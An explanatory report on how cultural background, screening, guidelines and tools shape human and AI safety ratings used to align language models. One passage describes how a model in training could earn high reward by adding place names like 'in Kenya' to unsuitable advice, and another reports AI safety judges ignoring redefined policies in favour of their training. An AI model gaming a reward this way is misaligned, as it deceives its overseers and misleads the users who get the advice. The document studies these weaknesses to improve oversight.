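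Missing local knowledge can be hard to notice. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. One post joked that the trees in Harlem are there as free public transport. The joke compares Black people to monkeys, but it seems like harmless nonsense to anyone who doesn't know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Most South African raters did not call it hateful, while most raters in each of the other four countries did. South Africans are familiar with racism, so these raters probably didn't get the reference.

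Raters sometimes all understand a post but still disagree about it in ways that more facts could not resolve. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, describe a comment whose writer asks in disgust when the Roman Catholic Church will wise up. None of the eight raters from more secular countries found it offensive, but all five from more traditional countries did.

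Differences between raters can also reflect both knowledge and values. In one post from Singapore, someone complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Most Australian and British raters called this hateful, and most Singaporeans did not. The Singaporeans may have better understood how people there talk about one another, or they may have been more tolerant of such complaints. Malays are also a minority in Singapore, so most raters there may have had little reason to feel insulted. A developer could learn more by asking raters what the post means before asking whether it is acceptable.

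### The argument for local raters

The argument that only local raters can judge local harm goes roughly like this:

1. Whether an output is harmful depends partly on local facts and values.
2. People who live in a place know its facts and share its values.
3. Outsiders cannot make up for what they lack, even with good reference material.
4. Therefore, only local raters can judge local harm.

The malaria example shows that harm depends partly on place. The other two premises are much less certain, because people in the same country disagree a lot, people move between countries, and outsiders can learn.

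### Disagreement within countries

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, provided an early basis for comparing safety ratings between countries. They used 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States, and later removed 13 for poor work. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, rather than the usual three to five, on 24 safety criteria. If a rater answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation or similar problems, the researchers counted that rater's verdict as unsafe.

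Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed 306 of these conversations with a statistical model that separates the effect of a rater's country from differences between individuals. The odds that an Indian rater would call a conversation unsafe were about 2.9 times those for an American. That is a gap of 1.05 on the model's log-odds scale, but individuals typically differed from their own country's average by about 1.8 on the same scale. These figures imply that if one American and one Indian were chosen at random, the American would be more likely to call a conversation unsafe about a third of the time. Country accounted for only 7.6% of the variation between raters.

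Aroyo and colleagues also had 104 Americans rate a separate set of 350 conversations. The majority of these raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations, mostly by rating as safe what the experts had rated unsafe. A developer could therefore get quite different labels depending on which local people it hires as raters.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered many more countries. Its 4,309 raters, in 21 countries grouped into eight regions, judged the offensiveness of 4,554 English social media comments. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, and the equivalent score between regions was 0.09 to 0.11. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately included many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. Even so, raters agreed only slightly more with people from their own region than with people from other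 regions.

In Saakyan and colleagues' figures for the same data, differences between comments and their topics account for about 22% of the variation in ratings, and consistent differences between raters account for another 22%. Culture explains only about one percentage point of the differences between raters. The remaining variation, more than half of the total, comes from individual reactions to particular comments and from noise.

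Across eight datasets, culture explained an average of about 5% of the variation between raters, roughly the same as age, gender and ethnicity combined. The highest figure was 18%, for ratings of stereotypes in AI-generated pictures. But in that dataset, people from each culture rated a different set of pictures, so differences between the pictures may explain some of that 18%.

Lee and colleagues compared agreement between countries with agreement between random groups of raters. Five people in each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label. On average, two countries gave the same label to 78.8% of posts, with a range from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Pairs of groups drawn at random from all the raters agreed more often, by 2.58 standard deviations, so nationality mattered. But with 1,580 posts, that gap can't be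 more than about 2.6 percentage points. Most of the disagreement between two countries would therefore also appear between two random groups of five.

Other datasets show more agreement within countries, though raters from the same country still disagree. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), Chinese raters called 63% of items hate speech and American raters 51%. Agreement within each of five countries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.39 and 0.47. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asia, raters agreed strongly about safe and harmful items but much less about sensitive ones.

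These results seriously weaken the claim that people in a place share its values. They are much weaker evidence about local knowledge, because the researchers mostly chose general English texts rather than questions that depend on local facts. Averages can also hide rare but important cases. If one question in 500 depends on knowing about malaria, and every Kenyan rater gets it right while every Norwegian gets it wrong, country will explain almost none of the overall variation, even though that question could be the most important in the set.

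### How many verdicts depend on the group

For oversight, it matters more how often including another group changes the verdict on an answer. Saakyan and colleagues tried to measure this using a map of national values by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Together the axes divide countries into four groups.

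For each item, the researchers estimated H, the probability that most people in a group would call it unsafe. They then calculated the probability that group q would be the only one to do so:

S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

Here r, s and so on are the other groups with enough ratings. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if S was above 0.5 for one group, since leaving that group out would probably change the item's label to safe. The table also gives their results for a stricter threshold of 0.7. It leaves out a dataset with only nine usable items.

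| Material | Items compared | Sensitive (S above 0.5) | Sensitive (S above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES conversations | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| Posts from Lee and colleagues | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Comments from Davani and colleagues | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Descriptions of harmful topics | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that developers who leave out some groups could miss about 10% of unsafe items. But their percentages are shares of all items, not of unsafe ones. Chance could also account for many of these items, because some groups had very few raters. In Lee and colleagues' data, the three value groups typically had 15, 5 and 5 raters per post. If 40% of people in every group considered a post hateful, then by a rough calculation the method would still count it as culturally sensitive about 15% of the time. Chance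 would matter far less for posts that nearly everyone judges the same way, so it doesn't explain the whole result. The 10% figure is still probably too high, and repeating the analysis with raters assigned to groups at random would show by how much.

DICES provides better evidence because each conversation had many more raters. The Indian group considered 107 conversations unsafe that the American group did not, while the reverse was true of 23. If these differences were due to chance, the two numbers would be roughly equal. But the Indian raters may have been stricter about everything, like the strictest of the three psychiatrists, so the counts don't show whether they recognised harms that the Americans missed.

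### Language models as substitutes

If a language model could predict how each group would rate an item, a developer could avoid recruiting people around the world. Saakyan and colleagues tested two small models trained on the ratings, and prompted two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, to imitate raters from each group. They scored the predictions using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses unsafe items or flags safe ones.

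On Davani and colleagues' comments, the only data in this test with all four groups, the models did not reliably beat a program that labels everything unsafe. That program would score about 0.53 for the secular group with survival values and 0.68 for the traditional group with self-expression values, and all four models scored about the same or lower. The models beat the program on DICES and on Lee and colleagues' posts.

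The two trained models were somewhat better at picking out items on which groups might disagree. They scored 0.72 and 0.71 at telling culturally sensitive comments from unanimously safe ones, compared with 0.67 for flagging every comment. Saakyan and colleagues suggest using such models to decide which items people should rate first. That seems reasonable, but the advantage over flagging everything is small, and a developer who asks people only about flagged items would never learn which ones the model had missed.

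These were small models, so the results don't settle how well the best current ones would do. In Hu, Baumann and colleagues' *SimBench* (2025), the best of 45 models scored 40.8 out of 100 at predicting how groups of people answer questions. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Models had more trouble with religious and ideological groups. Larger models did better, and newer ones may well improve on them, but a developer would still need fresh human ratings to check them, especially for current events.

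### People who have moved

Someone who grew up in Kisumu and now lives in Oslo could count as local to either place. Saakyan and colleagues examined this using PRISM's chatbot ratings, which came from people born in 69 countries and living in 34. Country of birth predicted their safety ratings slightly better than country of residence, though it explained only 1.4% of the variation between raters.

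The raters in another dataset all lived in Britain or the United States but were born in 50 countries. Birthplace predicted their ratings too, but it did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. This is weak evidence that people keep their values when they move, and a reason for developers not to define "local" by current address alone.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend using the country where a rater was born or has lived longest as a stand-in for culture. That makes sense for values but can be a mistake for local knowledge, where a recent arrival may be the better rater. Someone who left Kisumu ten years ago may still share many of its values without knowing that the nearest clinic has closed or that a once-harmless word has become an insult.

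### Outsiders with reference material

There is little direct evidence on whether outsiders can make up for missing knowledge. The raters for *Harm or Humor* (2026), a collection of jokes, could look up unfamiliar terms, cultural references and dialect, but the study did not test whether this helped.

The posts Lee and colleagues studied suggest that outsiders can sometimes recognise hateful posts from another culture without help. One post used a British slur for Travellers, and most raters in Singapore, South Africa and the United States called it hateful, although most Australians did not. Lee and colleagues attribute disagreements mostly to different readings of sarcasm and to personal bias on divisive topics, and a reference book would probably do little to resolve either.

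Raters also have to realise that they are missing something before they can look it up. In Davani and colleagues' study, raters could choose "I do not understand this message". Raters in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand chose it about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. Yet some of the comments concerned American politics, which people in the United States should have understood best. Perhaps some raters were more willing to admit confusion, but whatever the reason, that option is a poor measure of who lacks local knowledge.

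Developers should attach the relevant facts to each item instead of waiting for raters to look them up, but someone has to know which facts the raters need.

Local people may also need help to apply what they know. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), eight people who understood Myanmar's society and politics labelled posts in pairs. Their agreement rose from 69% to 93% over four rounds of training and discussion. Hate speech was rare, so the pairs would often have agreed by chance, but their knowledge of the country evidently hadn't made the labelling rules obvious.

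A direct test would give the same items to local raters, outsiders with a short factual briefing and outsiders without one. Each rater would first explain what an item means and what might happen if someone acted on it, then judge whether it is acceptable. If the briefed outsiders matched the locals' explanations but not their judgments, they would have acquired the local knowledge without sharing the local values.

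Until someone runs that test, the claim that only local raters can judge local harm is too strong. Local raters are often the best source of local facts, and one well-informed person may be enough to catch a dangerous answer. Judging values takes more people, because no single resident can represent a country, and even a large sample may leave out the people at risk. Davani and colleagues, for example, did not analyse caste, so their Indian ratings can't show whether people from oppressed castes see insults that others miss. And if a majority in some country approves of abuse against a minority, a good sample will show that approval, but the abuse is still harmful.

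### Whether reward models learn the difference

Even when raters recognise a local harm, their judgement will affect training only if the reward model learns correctly from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* with CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions. The questions cover ten cultures, each associated with a different language, and four subjects: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language.

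A reward model had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers created the good answers by giving strong language models accurate reference material about the culture, and the bad ones by giving models material that didn't match. The highest average score was 76.5%, and the ten best reward models mostly scored higher in German than in Arabic.

On CARB, reward models did best on safety and worst on values. The safety questions came from collections of toxic text, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model would recognise dangerous medical advice in a particular country. The values questions came from the World Values Survey, so they partly test facts about public opinion. A reward model can get them right by predicting what people in a country tend to say, but its score doesn't show whether those people's views should guide the answer.

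The researchers then altered 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to see what the scores depended on. They changed the cultural content while keeping the name of the culture, which should affect the score a lot. They also removed the name, translated the answer or rephrased it, which should affect the score much less. The best reward models responded mainly to the content, but seven of the ten tested responded more to the superficial changes.

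If a reward model's score depends more on the words "in Kenya" than on the advice that follows, a language model in training can earn a high score by adding those words to advice meant for Norway. The same words might fool a rater who knows little about Kenya. Some reward models also favoured English answers when the question was in another language.

CARB scores seem to predict how well a reward model works in training. Researchers trained the same language model with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting models on other cultural benchmarks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in performance. Scores on a general-purpose test translated from English explained less than 10%, so translating such a test evidently doesn't make it a test of local knowledge.

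Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to write criteria suited to the culture before judging answers. This raised a small model's score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. But similar training on the researchers' data raised a rival method's score from 54.6% to 75.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the training examples, not the written criteria.

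## Choosing raters and what they compare

Developers use different criteria to choose raters, whether they want local knowledge or something else. Some companies check whether applicants give the same answers as their own staff, or test them on skills such as spotting factual errors. Others fill quotas by age, gender or ethnicity, ask for professional credentials such as a medical licence, or recruit in a particular country.

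The best method depends on what the ratings are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, such as whether a dose is correct or what most people find offensive. In the authority role, they help decide how the model should behave, as members of a group that represents the public.

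When a rater and the developer disagree, what should happen depends on the rater's role. A developer can freely overrule a rater hired for extension, because that rater's job is to answer as the developer would. Ignoring a doctor's evidence in the same way would be irrational. A panel has authority only if it represents the population and the developer has accepted that its decisions count. Raters hired for extension can therefore catch a model that departs from the developer's wishes, but they are poorly suited to catching the developer's own mistakes.

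Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into parts and choosing raters for each. For the fever question, the developer could set the tone itself, ask doctors whether the advice is safe, and let a public panel decide how much medical advice a chatbot should give.

### Hiring people who agree with the developer

OpenAI wanted raters for InstructGPT who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at identifying harmful answers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers' labels, using about 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the cultural groups whose sensitive speech they felt able to identify.

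A test like this removes careless applicants, but it can also remove people who know something the researchers don't. Suppose a fifth of the test items depend on whether malaria is common, and the researchers have assumed that it isn't. If an applicant from Kisumu matches the researchers on 90% of the other items but none of the malaria items, they would score 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and fail. Someone who shares the researchers' assumption would score 90% and pass.

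Screening can then make the raters look more reliable than they are. If 30% of applicants would have chosen the malaria test and 70% the advice to wait, two random applicants would agree on those items 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two raters who passed the screening would agree every time, so anyone who measured agreement only after screening would think the question was easy.

It's less clear that screening removed much disagreement among InstructGPT's raters. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and these raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. If screening had a large effect, the screened group should have agreed more. But this comparison doesn't show what people outside the vendors' pools would have thought, and both groups worked for the same company on similar tasks.

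A safer test would score applicants only on items with one defensible answer, such as whether a summary contradicts its source. The developer could also include contested items, unscored, and ask applicants to explain their choices. The applicant from Kisumu could then mention malaria before any training began.

### How guidelines decide the answer

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. It resembles a survey because it collects and combines people's judgements, and content moderation because those judgements determine what a model may produce. Surveys are normally meant to find out what people think, but in RLHF the developer tells raters in advance what good behaviour means, then filters out or merges their disagreements. Even if the raters are well chosen, the data may reflect the developer's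 guidelines more than the raters' own views.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for training models that handle both images and text, requires raters to ignore safety concerns, moral responsibility and any attempt to discourage harm when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. So a detailed diet plan scores higher than a question about eating disorders, even if the rater thinks a helpful adviser would ask that question. The method sensibly rates safety separately, but the helpfulness score alone doesn't show what the rater would have recommended.

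InstructGPT's guidelines set different priorities for training and for the final evaluations, so a rater following them could have preferred opposite answers in the two tasks.

*Helpful or Safe?* reports how often three scoring models agreed with the choices in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset labelled by an AI judge. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed 73% and 75% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed 45% of the time. This fits the idea that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. But 45% is close to the 50% that a scorer unrelated to the labels would get, and many of the pairs may have had nothing to do with safety.

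Raters still need guidelines. Without them, raters would interpret "helpful" in their own ways, and their ratings couldn't be compared. The evidence from D'Alonzo and colleagues comes from a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents, which can't show how often a guideline overrode a rater's view. A developer could measure that by having two different panels rate the same answers under two different guidelines. If the labels changed more with the guideline than with the panel, hiring a more diverse panel would achieve little until the developer also changed the guideline.

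Small changes in a question's wording can also change the rater's role. A rater answering Coyne's example, "Which best fits company policy?", extends the company's own judgement. A rater asked whether most people would find an answer offensive gives evidence about other people, while one asked whether the system should be able to produce that answer is invited to decide.

### Representative panels and identical answers

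A representative panel can reveal a range of views that screened raters miss. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts in a local language, each person chose the best of four answers. Two answers expressed opposite values, such as religious and secular ones, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary reply from the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

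The researchers then placed people and 21 language models on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. In every country, people's choices were spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers almost all fell in the corner that combines secular and self-expression values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% by taking the lowest score that the models received on each axis and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It doesn't measure how often people liked the models' answers. Their main analysis also left out every case where someone had chosen the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how satisfied people are with what models already write. An AI judge placed the models' answers on the map, and it was 80–91% accurate on answers whose values the researchers knew. The models still vary strikingly little,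 which causes a problem for any panel.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would not. In simplified form, a reward model could represent this as:

reward = w × t + everything else

Here t is 1 if the answer mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much the rater values such a mention. In the Bradley–Terry formula, w appears only in the term w × (t_A − t_B). If neither answer mentions faith, this term is zero and the rater's choice contains no information about w, however many religious people are on the panel.

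Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling the same model several times, or several models once each. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, on average only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making word choice more random didn't reliably help. If each answer independently had a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would include a traditional answer about 15% of the time. A developer would need 23 answers for a 60% chance of including one, which is more than a rater would want to compare.

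Negatively correlated sampling is meant to make each kind of answer less likely to appear again once it has been included. To do this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn from these sets, using prompts from PRISM. An AI judge chose the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling, they did better about 70–90% of the time. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results. This allows a fair comparison of the sampling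 methods but doesn't show that religious or secular people would prefer the new models.

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of which are not in English. A separate group of 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries made the comparisons and explained their choices in 44% of them. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. The full group is not nationally representative, but it includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

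Raters wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation themselves, so they knew what they meant and which circumstances they had left out, which hired raters normally don't know. They may still have been inventing questions for pay, and nobody followed up on what happened next.

The same method could help with missing facts. A developer could ask for one fever answer that assumes a nearby clinic, one that assumes malaria is common, one that assumes a very young baby, and one that asks for more information. If the developer asked only for answers that reflect different values, all four might tell the parent to wait, just in different words.

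### Pools built from demographic groups

A representative sample of 100 people may include only a few from a minority. Recruiting equal numbers from each group avoids this. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a dataset for which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. They chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Participants scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it.

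Most group differences were small. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.5 means no difference. For women compared with men, the probability was 0.55. Both figures moved closer to 0.5 when raters judged how others would feel, so asking raters to predict the public's view instead of giving their own removes part of the difference between groups.

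The researchers also simulated a typical safety review with five ratings per image. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters, then checked whether the group called the image unsafe while the others called it safe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images where the group and the others split this way at least half the time. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that everyone else passed, while White raters missed 17 that the rest flagged.

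The 24 to 28 images are about 5–6% of the 450 in the bias category. That share matters if nobody else would have caught them, but chance probably contributed. Each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image, and drawing five of the six 100 times gives nearly the same average each time. If those six people happened to be unusually strict about an image, the repeated draws would not reveal it.

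Raters who had followed a written safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse pool considered harmful, as did two automatic classifiers. This could be evidence that guidelines leave out some kinds of harm. However, Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of the policy from that of the people applying it. They also used the higher of each participant's two harm scores, which made the diverse pool stricter.

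A group that gives more high scores may see more harm or may just use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tried to distinguish these with a measure of how well scores respond to the severity of a violation. They needed a reference verdict, U, which is 1 if an item is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A group whose scores, S, respond well should meet two conditions:

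P(U = 1 | S = s) rises as s rises

P(S ≥ s | U = 1) ≥ P(S ≥ s | U = 0)

A developer can check whether each step up the scale means an item is more likely to be unsafe, and whether unsafe items get higher scores than safe ones. Someone who gives 4 to dangerous images and uses 1, 2 and 3 interchangeably could do well on the second check and badly on the first. A developer shouldn't treat a 3 from that person as worse than a 2.

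Which groups did worst depended on who supplied the reference. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first condition when experts following guidelines supplied it, and Black groups did worst on both conditions when the other participants did. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups see it, and they warn developers not to use the measure to exclude anyone.

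Mishra and colleagues suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group. This would fill the quotas, but "most responsive" means closest to the chosen reference, so it could repeat the problem with InstructGPT's screening. A pool could have equal numbers from all 30 groups and still contain mainly the people in each group who agree with the developer's experts. A developer should first read the items on which a group differs from the reference, as Mishra and colleagues also recommend.

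This kind of check is still needed when raters have professional credentials, since even the three psychiatrists who trained together on the same rating scales disagreed widely.

### Raters with search engines and AI assistants

A developer can help raters find the relevant facts instead of hiring people who already know them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways for people to check preference data. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge that particular comparison. In the third, they followed a full protocol that also let them use search engines and AI assistants. They had to search for facts and have code run, but they made the final judgement themselves.

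The researchers trained a reward model on each set of checked data and averaged its scores on reward model benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
| Added data checked by people without help | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Added data checked with AI-written notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Added data checked with the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each method used a different set of comparisons, and scores from these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before checking. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. In a separate test, having language models check the data without human examples added only 0.1 points. Tools seem to have made people much more useful, at least for this kind of checking.

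The benchmarks include mathematics, coding and factual questions, where a search or a test run can show which answer is better. This probably explains much of the gain, and that part would not carry over to questions that depend on the user. A rater in Oslo can learn from a search that malaria is common in Kisumu, but not that the parent lives there. The AI-written notes could also narrow raters' views. If the notes for the fever question describe a good answer as clear and complete, they steer the rater away from the reply that asks the child's age.

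### AI judges and unfamiliar rules

An AI judge can read a user profile, a local law and a long safety policy in seconds, but it may not use them when it makes a judgement. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One experiment gave judges explanations of terms they might not know. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms made no consistent difference, and judges kept over 70% of their verdicts. The judges may have already known most of the terms, and explanations shouldn't change a correct verdict. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

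In the second, more worrying experiment, the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" in the judges' instructions. One new definition allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content, while another banned even neutral information about sensitive subjects. More than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual prompts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. Judges also applied the original definition about as well without being given it, so they were evidently relying on what they had learned in training.

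The judges could follow the new rules. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers kept the classification the same but called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". Most also perfectly applied an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. It may be reasonable for a model to resist calling every mention of self-harm safe, but a developer with a stricter local policy would face the same resistance.

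These results seem to conflict with those of Malaviya and colleagues, whose AI judges reacted more strongly than people to facts about the user, but the tasks were different. Choosing the answer that better fits a list of facts doesn't require a judge to abandon a boundary it learned in safety training. Newer models may also do better than these 13, and Alloula and colleagues found large differences between judges.

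A developer can check its AI judge with pairs of cases that should get different verdicts. For example, the judge could rate the same advice to wait out a fever for a family in Oslo and for one in Kisumu, where malaria is common. If both get the same score, adding the location to the judge's instructions has had no effect. Agreement with human raters on ordinary questions won't reveal this, because the judge's training usually leads it to the right answer there.

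### Preferences built from surveys

Existing surveys cover far more countries than any preference dataset. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned some of the answers from a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries into training data. For each of 20 countries, they took 100 respondents who together matched the population by sex, age and education. They used a language model to generate situations in which a respondent's values mattered, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preferences.

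The process preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using their survey answers and 78% of the time using their synthetic preferences. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The researchers then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people compared answers from some of these versions with answers from other models and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the new model over the original with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the difference was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, so the synthetic preferences did at least as well as real ones on this question.

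The comparison used 36 prompts on which an AI judge had found the largest differences between the models, so the gap on everyday questions is probably smaller. Evaluators judged what was typical, not what was good advice, so a reply could be rated typically Japanese and still be wrong for the Japanese person who asked. The trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. All the synthetic preferences are in English.

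Nobody in the survey saw a chatbot's answer, which is the more basic problem for oversight. Their responses can suggest how much weight people in a country give to family or obedience, but not whether they would notice a dangerous dose in one. The data also reproduces whatever people said, including that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues leave developers to decide what to do with such views.

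### What each kind of rater adds

The costs in the table come from different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. The prices for an ordinary human judgement and for one from an AI judge are Lambert's estimates. The figure for demographic groups is what Rastogi and colleagues paid participants, divided by the number of images.

| Type of rater | Context gained | Context still missing | Cost |
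|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors screened for agreement | The developer's own standards | Anything the developer has overlooked | A dollar or more per judgement |
| Professionals | Knowledge of their field | The user's circumstances and local services | Professional fees, often for several people per answer |
| Local residents | Local language, laws and services | The individual user, and specialist knowledge | Recruitment and training in each place |
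| Representative panel | The range of views in a population | Specialist knowledge, and views on answers no model offered | $28–90 an hour for Community Alignment's raters |
| Equal-sized demographic groups | Harms that a majority may miss | Differences within each group, and the user's circumstances | About $14 per image for some 32 ratings |
| Raters with search and AI tools | Public facts, and the results of running code | Private facts about the user, and facts nobody thinks to check | Extra time for each judgement |
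| AI judges | Facts and rules in their instructions, if they use them | Local rules that conflict with their training | Less than a cent per judgement |
| Synthetic preferences from surveys | Broad values from many countries | Local facts, and people's reactions to real answers | Mostly computing, once a survey exists |

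## Testing a model across the places where it is used

Suppose doctors in Oslo have approved a model's answers to the fever question. Their approval is evidence about how the model does in Oslo, but a developer who wants to offer it in Kisumu needs to know whether it would do as well there. Hiring better raters won't show this if all the questions they see come from one place. The developer has to test the same model in both places, each time with judges who know that place.

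### Changing one thing at a time

If a model scores lower on Swahili questions from Kisumu than on English questions from Oslo, the cause could be the language, the risk of malaria, the distance to a clinic or a stricter group of raters. A better test changes the place and the language separately. The developer could ask a question in English about a family in Oslo, then in English about a family in Kisumu, then in Swahili about the same Kisumu family. A drop in score from the first version to the second would point to the place, and a drop from the second to the third would point to the language. The same raters, who know Kisumu and read both languages, should judge the last two versions so that a change of raters can't explain a difference between them.

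*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind by varying the user's task. For example, many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw away bread, and a user might mention a plan to do so in a short message about nothing else or as a minor detail in a longer request about something else. The test contains 200 short messages and 1,000 longer requests, which AI models drafted around the same customs and laws in ten countries. Ten leading models identified the problem in 83.2% of the short messages but only 49.9% of the longer requests, and every model did worse on the longer ones. A developer who tested only the short messages would have correctly concluded that the models had mostly learned the local norms, but would have missed that they often failed to apply them.

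The same study is less informative about differences between countries, because it tested each country in only one language. Models noticed 69.5% of the problems in the American requests and 37.7% in the Indian ones, which were in Hindi. When the researchers repeated the test in English, the models noticed more problems for the countries with non-European languages and fewer for those with European ones. Language therefore probably explains part of India's low score, but the main results can't separate the effect of language from that of country.

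### What an average hides

Even a well-designed test can mislead a developer who looks only at the overall score. In a hypothetical example, raters have judged 1,000 answers about children's health.

| Group | Answers | Acceptable | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish children in malarial areas | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| All other children | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

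The model passes 95% of the time overall but fails four in ten of the children at highest risk. If the next version failed six in ten of them, the overall score would fall by only one percentage point, which most developers would ignore.

Reporting each group's results separately solves this but requires more data. With 50 answers, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing that to five points takes about 370 answers. If a group makes up 5% of conversations, a developer sampling at random would need about 7,400 conversations to get 370 from that group. Deliberately collecting extra cases from the small group takes much less work, and the developer can then weight them by the group's actual share of conversations when calculating the average.

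No developer can test a model for every combination of circumstances. Ten languages, five age bands and four regions make 200 groups, which would need 74,000 ratings at 370 per group. The developer has to decide where a failure would do the most harm, and vulnerable users are an obvious place to start.

### Translated tests and local tests

Developers can test a model in a new country by translating an existing test or by asking people there to write one. A translated test has the same questions everywhere, so differences in scores are evidence of how language affects the model. But it covers only the harms its original authors thought of. In South Korea, for example, many tenants give their landlord a large lump-sum deposit, known as jeonse, and criminals have found ways to steal it. A translated American fraud test would not include a question about this. A local test can, but its questions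 differ from those used in other countries, so a lower score in Korea may only mean that the Korean questions were harder.

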